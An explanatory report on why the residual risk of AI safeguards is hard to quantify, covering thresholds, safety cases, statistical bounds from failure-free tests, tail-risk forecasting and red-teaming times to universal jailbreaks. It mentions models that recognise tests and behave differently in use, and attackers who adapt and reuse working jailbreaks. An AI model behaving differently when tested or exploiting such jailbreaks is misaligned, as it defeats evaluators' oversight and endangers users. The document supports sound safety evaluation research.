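# Epistemic limits on quantifying whether AI safety measures are adequate

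## What an adequacy judgement is and why people want a number for it

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter the models' output, limit who may use them, and secure them against theft. An adequacy judgement is a decision about whether the risk left after these safeguards is acceptable for a given use. Developers make this judgement before they release a model, and outside evaluators and regulators then have to decide whether to believe it. Usually nobody can calculate the remaining risk, or show convincingly that it is below a stated figure.

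A release from September 2026 shows what the decision involves. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had a new model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and it offered the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has safeguards that block dangerous work in biology, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the release, reports what testers found, much of it on a version with the refusals removed. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that the company had marked in advance as notable. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Biologists who worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model rated its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an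 AI system than without it. Their median rating on a scale from 0 to 4 was 2, which stands for saving an expert meaningful time, though one of the chemists rated it 0.

None of these figures is a probability of harm. Anthropic got from them to a decision by describing the risk in words. It listed its protections, including automated classifiers that screen conversations in real time, a bounty programme for people who report weaknesses, and security against model theft. With these in place, it judged the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be "low, but still not negligible", and went ahead.

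### Estimate, uncertainty and standard

That judgement contains an estimate of residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place), some uncertainty about the estimate, and a standard for deciding whether the result is good enough. The estimate was "low, but still not negligible". The uncertainty was considerable, and Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model has reached CB-1, the lower of its two biological thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon capable of catastrophe. It reaches CB-2, the higher threshold, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and concluded that it had not reached CB-2.

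The estimate and the thresholds do not quite match, because the estimate is about harm and the thresholds are about what the model can do. A model that reaches CB-1 needs strong safeguards, but the threshold does not specify how much risk may remain once they are in place.

Verbal ratings also make it hard to tell an estimate from the uncertainty around it. In the same document, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after reports of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Someone who saw only the two ratings could not tell whether the models had become more dangerous or the company less sure of them. A yes-or-no verdict conveys even less, because it doesn't show how clear the judgement was. Anthropic also concluded that CB-2 was out of reach for an earlier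 model, Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

Risk has a fairly settled meaning, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people then comes to 0.1 expected deaths a year, the same as a 1 in 10 chance per year of a single death. Many regulators don't treat these as equivalent and set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many. They largely agree on the limit for a single death, about one in a million per year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited in the paper found accepted likelihoods ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Differences that large reflect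 views about what society should tolerate, and better measurement of the risk would not remove them.

### Chance, ignorance and confidence

A commuter has caught the same bus on 2,500 mornings, and it was late on 125 of them, or one in twenty. She knows this rate but can't tell whether the bus will be late tomorrow. Her uncertainty is aleatory, meaning it comes from chance variation, and another month of catching the bus won't reduce it. Her neighbour, who moved in last week, guesses from the look of the timetable that the bus is late one day in twenty. He also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and a month of catching the bus would remove much of it.

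If the bus then comes late three mornings in a row, the commuter has seen 128 late days in 2,503, and the estimate stays at about 5%. If the neighbour gives his guess the weight of twenty days' experience, one of them late, he now has four late days in 23, and his estimate rises to about 17%.

Much of Anthropic's ignorance about its model resembles the neighbour's. Whether the model can guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known weapon depends on facts about the model and such people, so better trials would reduce the uncertainty. Whether anyone will try this year is partly a matter of chance, but there is also plenty of ignorance because would-be attackers hide their intentions. When the uncertainty in an estimate is mostly epistemic, one new finding can change the estimate greatly, and readers can't tell this from the number alone.

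A risk figure also doesn't show how sure anyone should be that it is right. Suppose a developer claims its model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to some catastrophe this year. Confidence that this claim is true is a separate probability, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun all day, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, the resulting 95% describes the forecaster's reliability, which is separate from the forecast even when the forecast is itself a probability.

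Even a little doubt about a safety argument can raise the overall risk well above the figure the argument supports. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in its claim that the chance of catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000, and that the true chance is 1 in 100 if the claim is wrong. The overall chance could then be as high as 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or roughly 0.0006. That is about 1 in 1,700, six times the claimed figure, and most of it comes from the possibility that the developer has made a mistake. To some extent, developers can make a weaker claim in order to be more confident in it. As Barrett and colleagues point out, a claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all is very strong and therefore hard to be confident in. A claim that the probability of damage above a certain sum is no more than some stated percentage is weaker, and a developer may be able to support it better.

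### Thresholds and safety cases

A capability threshold, such as CB-1 or CB-2, is a level of model ability at which a developer has said that it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has a threshold close to CB-1, under which a model counts as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution. Crossing a threshold triggers the safeguards, but somebody must still decide whether they are sufficient. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Before releasing it, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is another standard stated in words rather than as a number.

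A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm itself. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, and Britain's nuclear regulator has comparable limits for the risk of death to a member of the public. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest, for example, that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. In 2024 they found no company that appeared to have such a limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers still relied on capability thresholds as a proxy for risk.

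A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Its author starts with a top claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, the top claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. It rests on the claims that the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. This is an argument from inability. If the system could cause harm, the developer would have to argue instead that it can control or trust the system. Safety cases are compatible with thresholds, since a threshold can define "unacceptable" and the case can give reasons to think the system stays within that limit.

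Even if risk is what matters, capability thresholds are preferred mostly because developers can assess capabilities more easily. A developer can test a model's abilities in-house before release, but to estimate risk it must also know how many people want to cause the harm, how skilled they are and how well society would cope with an attempt. Governments hold much of the intelligence on those questions, and companies hold the knowledge of the models. Past incidents supply little data, so estimates have to rely on modelling and expert opinion. Koessler and colleagues consider these estimates too unreliable to decide a release by themselves. They would have companies write down risk thresholds first, use them to work out which capabilities would be dangerous enough to matter, and then rely mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions.

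Capability thresholds are an incomplete proxy for risk. As Ziosi and colleagues observe, they mostly capture the possibility of harm and often leave out the circumstances that make it more or less likely. A model's test scores stay the same when a country improves its defences against an outbreak, which lowers the risk from the model, and when a new group of capable attackers appears, which raises it. A developer that ignores likelihood can therefore be either too strict or too lax.

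### What a number would add

Numbers are attractive partly because people can compare them and add them up. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launch rules, which once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. A later rule replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all of them together, which is close to the old total of 90. Nobody can add up three risks that a company has called "low". Common units also help a company decide where to put its effort. If it estimates that biological misuse will cause ten times as many deaths as cyberattacks, it has a reason to work on biology first, whereas capability thresholds for the two domains may correspond to quite different levels of risk without anyone noticing.

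Numbers also matter for accountability. A company that has fixed a limit in advance will find it harder to see an estimate and then decide it is acceptable. The November 2026 successor to the September model shows what outsiders miss when there is no such limit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as before, one underlying model with biology safeguards on the version open to all users, and the company again concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he also asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and called such assessments "a function of vibes". He thought the method mostly leads to good decisions but doubted that it would catch a sudden jump in ability ahead of time. Without an answer to his question, even an outsider who trusts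 the verdict cannot tell what evidence would have reversed it.

A number could also help developers decide when to stop safety work, since engineers can always run another test. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a figure for confidence could serve this purpose, at least for systems where the possible harm is modest. Where the possible harm is extreme, maximum effort may be necessary whatever the figure. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much rigour each level of risk requires. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, has no such standard, so each developer decides for itself how much assurance is enough.

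Ziosi and colleagues raise the main worry, which is that scores can compress uncertainty and create a "false sense of precision", especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. Incentives are also a problem. A firm limit on acceptable risk prevents one kind of motivated reasoning, but Koessler and colleagues concede that it also gives companies a stronger motive to produce low estimates, and the estimates involve so much judgement that a company could get the result it wants and have it look scientific.

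Reporting a range instead of a single figure solves part of this problem and is more honest, but it may be no use for the decision. If a developer can only say that the annual chance of catastrophe is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, and the limit is 1 in 10,000, the safety measures could be either adequate or inadequate. Verbal ratings have the same problem, though it is harder to see, since "low" could mean anything in that range. So the case for numbers depends a good deal on how narrow a developer can make the range.

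### Where tight bounds come from

An upper bound is a figure that the true failure rate or risk is shown not to exceed, at a stated level of confidence and under stated assumptions. It is tight if it is close enough to the true value to settle a decision. A factory that makes pressure valves can establish such a bound by opening and closing thousands of identical valves millions of times and counting the failures. The valves it sells are the same as the ones it tested, and customers use them at the pressures they were built for. Engineers have also taken apart enough broken valves to know what to look for, such as fatigued springs and worn seals. The bound depends on repeated events, stable conditions and known ways of failing.

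AI systems have the first of these only in part. A developer can put a million requests through a filter and count how many dangerous ones get past, which gives a record of repeated events. There is no comparable record for the catastrophes that the thresholds are meant to prevent, and the path from a missed request to a finished weapon is long and poorly understood.

Conditions are largely unstable. Claude Fable 5.2 came ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and even while a model stays the same, users connect it to new tools and attackers change their methods in response to its safeguards. The ways AI systems fail are also largely unknown. Koessler and colleagues say that how these systems work and why they fail is poorly understood, and they count "unknown unknowns" among the reasons to distrust the estimates. A developer can therefore hope to tightly bound how often a particular filter misses a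 particular kind of request, as long as the filter and the requests stay the same, but it has no comparable way to tightly bound the chance that its model helps to cause a catastrophe.

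## How far failure-free tests can bound the failure rate

Suppose a model and the requests it receives stay the same, and a developer picks 10,000 of those requests at random and finds no harmful answers. The true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be 1 in 50,000, because a model with that rate would give no harmful answers to 10,000 requests about four times in five. A rate of 1 in 100 is very unlikely, because it would produce about 100 failures on average.

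If each request independently has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting that chance to 5% gives p = ln(20)/n, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate that high would mean 300,000 failures a day. To show at that confidence level that the model fails no more than once a day on average, the developer would need about 3 billion clean tests. That equals three days of the model's entire traffic, and a person or program would have to check every answer.

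Raising the confidence level to 99% increases the bound only to 4.6/n, and a single failure increases the 95% bound only to about 4.7/n. Establishing a low failure rate is harder, because a bound ten times lower requires ten times as many tests.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run of tests this long would have less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on how plausible low rates were before testing.

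### The mileage problem

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could establish the equivalent bound for injuries in two months, by driving 3.9 million miles without one.

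These distances are minimums because they assume that no failures occur. If the cars kill people at about the human rate, a developer would need to observe 96 deaths to measure that rate to within 20%, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, the developer would need to drive them 11 billion miles. The safer the cars are, the longer it takes to measure their death rate, because there are fewer deaths to count.

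Waymo's robotaxis have since driven about as far as the smallest of these figures for deaths. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that they have covered 271 million miles without a driver. But Waymo accumulated those miles by running a taxi service, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could prove before the public rode in its cars. Waymo's record also includes failures, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply to it, and the company instead argues for its safety by comparison with human drivers.

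### What a clean record predicts

The Bayesian approach gives the probability of future test results. It starts from a prior, a set of beliefs about how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it on the results so far. The simplest prior treats every failure rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With this prior, the probability that the next m tests will be clean after n clean tests is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). This is the average of (1 − p)^(n + m) over all values of p, which is 1/(n + m + 1), divided by the average of (1 − p)^n, which is 1/(n + 1).

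After 10,000 clean requests, the next one is almost certain to be clean. But the chance that the next 10,000 are all clean is only about one half, and the chance that the next billion are all clean is about 1 in 100,000.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for software that runs continuously. If a program has run for time t₀ without failing, and the observer started with a uniform prior on its failure rate, the chance that it survives a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). It therefore has an even chance of running as long again. Littlewood and Strigini were interested in requirements such as the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer who starts with no other knowledge must watch the program run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before it has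 an even chance of surviving another billion.

A uniform prior is pessimistic for software from a competent team, so Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much a more favourable prior would help. In their example, the software must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has completed a 1,000-hour test without failing. For the test to raise one observer's estimate of that chance to 50%, the observer had to start at 46%. A second observer, with a different prior, had to start at 49.9%. Both observers therefore got nearly all of their confidence from their priors rather than from the test.

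A good development process is one possible source. If a company's methods have produced a sufficiently dependable product in all n past projects, the same formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project will too, so after six successes there is still a 1 in 8 chance that the seventh product falls short. Even this figure assumes that the projects are alike, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

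Finding and fixing faults is another possible source of confidence in a system, but the returns diminish. In test data from a military-style command and control program, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones are hard to find because they seldom cause failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure would show that it hadn't. AI developers who retrain a model whenever testers find a problem face the same difficulty, because tests the old version passed are only indirect evidence about the new one.

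Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers built a system this dependable, they would not know it until after a great deal of use. Some industries had already accepted this. The certification guidelines for airliner software set no numerical limit on software errors, on the grounds that available methods could not support one. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence looked, which encouraged them to add separate protection.

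### Starting from partial confidence

Prior confidence affects the result so much that assessors have to be careful about its source. A full Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors have evidence that detailed, so they usually pick a convenient curve. The choice makes little difference when the data contain many failures, but the result can depend heavily on the curve's shape when there are very few or none.

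Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor state only the beliefs that evidence can support, instead of a full prior distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to driverless cars. An assessor might state, for example, "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than the target". Many different priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the car's safety after the test results are taken into account, and reports that level of confidence.

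When the car has had no failures, the least favourable prior contains just two possible failure rates. It puts the whole 90% exactly at the design goal, which is the worst rate consistent with having met the goal. The other 10% goes just above the target, where the car is unacceptable but only barely, so that a clean record is as likely as it can be for a car that misses the target. Writing θ for the prior confidence, ε for the design goal and p for the target, the confidence after n clean miles is

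θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Kalra and Paddock's target is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the design goal is 100 times lower and prior confidence that it has been met is 90%, reaching 95% confidence means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, roughly doubling them. That takes about 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the original 275 million. The distance changes with the starting assumptions.

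| Confidence in the design goal before driving | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |

With a prior belief of 50%, the required driving distance is almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock calculated. It is much longer with a prior of 10%, so including prior beliefs doesn't always shorten the test.

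The design goal also has to be well below the target. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the car is twice as safe as the target, the required distance doubles to about 137 million miles. If the margin is tiny, driving hardly helps, because cars that narrowly meet or miss the target produce nearly identical records.

Even with strong prior confidence, the hardest cases require too many tests to be practical. For the model that handles a billion requests a day, 90% prior confidence in a much lower failure rate would reduce the number of failure-free tests needed from 3 billion to about 750 million, but hardly anyone who couldn't run 3 billion tests could run 750 million.

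The 90% also needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulation and simple safety subsystems, such as one whose only job is to stop the car. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional means and look up how often similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to have faults. They cannot do this for the machine-learning software that drives the car, because nobody yet knows how to prove such software correct. Developers of large language models have the same problem with the model itself, and earlier models have short records. They may do better with the simpler safeguards around the model, because engineers can at least specify what those should do.

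A co-author of this work made a similar point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers. The message defends the approach as more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's, because nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence before it reaches the road. It also concedes that strong claims "remain hard to prove" and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

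### What the shape of a prior can hide

Refusing to fill in unsupported beliefs can greatly increase the number of failure-free tests an assessor needs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers software that must have about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 demands without failure.

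Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the least favourable prior consistent with those probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 failure-free demands. This conservative requirement ranged from about 39,000 to 52,000 across the claims and range boundaries they tried. So an assessor who adopts the uniform prior because it looks neutral gets a tenfold reduction in testing from the prior's smooth shape.

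Failures widen the difference between priors. If the software fails once, the assessor with the uniform prior needs 9,229 demands in total, and can always make up for further failures with enough clean demands, but a conservative assessor may never be able to. Suppose the assessor has evidence that the failure rate probably lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, but no evidence about where in that range. The least favourable prior can put all of that probability at 1 in 1,000. Software that fails this often has only about a 95.5% chance of handling 46 demands, so once a failure has ruled out perfection, no number of clean tests will raise the assessor's estimate of that chance to 99%. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that separates low failure rates from very low ones before the test begins.

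Records that leave out details can also make a conservative assessment too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that should step in when a driverless car is about to do something unsafe. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. The assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor meets its design goal, reaches the required 95% after a long run without failures, and then sees one failure.

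If the log records only that the monitor failed, a finite number of further failure-free decisions can restore the assessor's 95% confidence. If the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, that confidence can drop to zero and stay there. This can happen because the assessor's stated beliefs cover only the total failure rate. They leave open the possibility that a good monitor fails only by missing dangers, in which case the false alarm must have come from a bad monitor. With the less detailed log, the assessor never has to consider this possibility. Evidence that even a good monitor sometimes fails in each way would rule it out, and a finite amount of extra testing would then be enough again. Someone who has only the less detailed log may not realise that this evidence is missing.

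### Estimating failures too rare to see

These calculations treat each test as a pass or a fail. Testers can learn more than that from a language model, because it can answer the same request differently each time. A refusal might come from a model that always refuses that request, or from one that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. They gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, its answer was harmful for 1.6% of requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share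 rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these hidden probabilities to predict failures at a larger scale than the test. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that the request produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of the danger often comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest probability rises as users send more requests. If it rises predictably, a developer can measure the trend on a small set of requests and extrapolate to a larger one.

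Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 100 chance and the worst of 100,000 has a 1 in 10 chance. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

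The method fits a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, after taking logarithms twice. It is justified by extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. According to the theory, the extreme values of many kinds of data should lie close to a straight line on this scale.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 requests to predict 90,000. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

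On average the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50, and since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Most of these errors concerned very small probabilities, and the average absolute error was less than 0.02. But at a billion requests a day, a system with a failure rate of 1 in a million rather than 1 in a billion would fail about 1,000 times a day instead of once.

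In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computing than measuring how often the model gave any useful harmful answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled real answers and checked them for key terms. The forecasts did well there too, and were right 75% of the time about whether any request would produce a harmful answer more than half the time. The largest extrapolation in the paper was three orders of magnitude. A developer with 1,000 test requests and a billion to predict would need to extrapolate over six, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

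### Sampling from a less safe copy

The method of Jones and colleagues needs good estimates of elicitation probabilities. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester has to sample tens of thousands of answers to measure that probability. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, an established technique for estimating rare events.

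Researchers can estimate how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from a less safe copy of it. They make the copy by steering the model, which means shifting its internal activity as it writes so that harmful answers become more common. They then sample answers from the copy and have another model judge which are harmful. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the copy would. Harmless answers get a weight of zero. The average of all the weights is the estimate of how often the original model gives harmful answers.

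For example, suppose the copy writes 500 answers and 100 of them are harmful. If the original was 2,000 times less likely than the copy to write each of those 100, each has a weight of 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate for the original of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If the tester had sampled 500 answers from the original instead, they would most likely all have been harmless, and the 3/n bound would have been 60 in 10,000.

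If the copy is steered too little, harmful answers stay rare, and if it is steered too much, it produces harmful answers that the original would hardly ever write, which makes the estimate erratic. Angell and colleagues choose the amount of steering automatically, using a tenth of the requests. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

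The estimates are hard to check below that level. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary answers included no harmful one, and such a result only shows that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion. The accuracy of an estimate that small depends on the copy producing the same kinds of harmful answer as the original, because the method misses any kind of failure that never appears in the sample.

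The method also has practical limits. The tester needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually don't have. The judge can make mistakes, and errors that favour the model lower the estimate however many samples the tester takes. Angell and colleagues also tested only small models that answer without lengthy reasoning, in exchanges of one request and one answer. The mathematics extends to reasoning models and longer conversations, but a conversation requires a model of how the user will reply, which could also be wrong.

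### When tests differ from use

Angell and colleagues also had another AI model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For the request estimated at 5 in a trillion, one rewording had a probability of 1.5 in 1,000, which is 300 million times higher. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be nearly useless for another wording of what a user would consider the same question.

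Testing many wordings of a request helps. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict accurately how bad the worst results from the remaining 70% would be. However, they divided the requests at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both groups. Predicting the worst results would be harder if users asked about subjects that the testers never thought of.

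Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that a program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to calculate one reliability from the other. A small gap in what the tests cover can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose 10,000 clean tests represent 99.9% of what users do with a model and leave out the other 0.1%. The developer knows nothing about the failure rate in that 0.1%, so in the worst case the model always fails there. The upper bound on the overall failure rate then rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 13 in 10,000. With a million more clean tests of the same kind, it would still be above 10 in 10,000.

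Waymo's long record left open how its cars would cope with some kinds of road. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that in November the company paused driverless freeway rides across the United States. Its cars had been involved in repeated incidents in construction zones, and California had called them an "imminent hazard". Waymo's total of 271 million miles is weak evidence of safety in freeway construction zones if only a small share of those miles were driven there.

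The formulas also require the tests to be independent. If a developer runs 100 scenarios 100 times each, and the model behaves almost identically on every run of the same scenario, the 10,000 results carry little more information than 100. The bound would then be closer to 3 in 100 than to 3 in 10,000. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which even small departures from independence significantly affected conservative estimates.

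A developer can partly address this by drawing test requests from recent traffic and repeating the tests as users' habits change. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts continuously after release for the same reason. Sampling recent traffic works best when people's requests don't depend on what the tests found. A random sample of past traffic is a poor guide when attackers look for requests the developer missed, or when a model recognises tests and may behave differently in use.

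## What tests show when attackers adapt and models recognise tests

Attackers do not choose their requests at random, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply to them. A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 settings, and someone guessing blindly needs about 5,000 tries on average. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, the same person needs at most 40, even though random testing would give the same success rate of one in 10,000. People who attack AI systems also learn from each attempt, so the share of requests that get through in a random test is a poor guide to how long they will need.

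Attackers also reuse requests that work. If one request in a billion gets past a safeguard, ordinary users will seldom send it, but an attacker who discovers it can send it every day and share it with others. The safeguard then fails nearly every time for those people, while the failure rate on ordinary traffic hardly changes.

### What a failed attack shows

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system or its safeguards fail. One success proves there is a weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that these testers didn't find one with the time, skill and tools they had.

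Suppose experts attack a safeguard for 300 hours without success. If their chance of success were the same in every hour, the 95% upper bound on their success rate would be 3/300, or one success per 100 hours. At that rate, 10,000 hours of attacks would produce an average of 100 successes. This bound applies only to attackers who search as the experts did. Someone with a new idea might succeed in the first hour, and the 300 hours of testing provide little evidence about how likely that is.

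The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, records how long its red-teamers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that defeats all of a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a summary of AISI's findings up to late 2025, this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. AISI could still bypass every system it tested in some way, and protection varied between companies.

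A 40-fold increase in the time to a first success is encouraging, but that time depends heavily on luck. If a team attacks two equally strong safeguards once each, with the same constant chance of success per hour, the second attack will take at least 40 times as long as the first about one time in 41. If each of AISI's times came from a single search, they would be fairly good evidence that safeguards had improved but poor evidence of how much. Assuming again that the chance of success per hour is constant during each search, the 95% confidence interval would run from almost no improvement to about a 1,600-fold improvement. Repeating the search with several teams would narrow this range but take considerably more expert time.

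### What "hours to break" can support

The number of hours it takes to break a safeguard is most useful for comparisons. If the same people attack an old and a new safeguard under the same conditions, and the new one consistently takes them longer, then it is harder for people like them to break. A long time also suggests that the safeguard will stop someone who gives up after an evening.

Converting those hours into the chance that somebody succeeds is much harder. Suppose a safeguard takes an expert 40 hours on average to break, and 1,000 hobbyists spend three hours each on it. Even if a hobbyist is only a hundredth as effective as the expert, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 53%. If that person publishes the attack, everyone else can repeat it in minutes. To estimate the risk, a developer would also have to know how many people are trying, how skilled they are, and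 what a successful attack would let them do.

Bug bounties bring in people with more varied ideas than a hired team has. But the number of reports is hard to interpret. A month with few reports could mean that the safeguard is strong, that the reward is too small, or that someone found a weakness and didn't report it.

Some developers assume in their planning that attacks will succeed. Anthropic's protections against known chemical and biological weapons, as described in its *Risk Report* (February 2026), include fixing the jailbreaks it finds and searching for universal ones that are widely available. With this approach, the risk depends partly on how long a successful attack stays usable, and the hours spent finding the attack don't measure that.

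### Low scores and hidden abilities

Capability tests have a similar gap. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, at least under those conditions, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. A low score therefore shows only what the testers managed to elicit, or draw out, from the model. To argue that a model is below a capability threshold, a developer needs an upper bound on its ability, which a failed task doesn't provide.

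METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, works hard to close this gap. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the software that gives it tools and manages its work, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, and check whether it cheated and whether it had enough room to work. This takes at least one or two weeks, but users have months, and one of them may find a better set-up.

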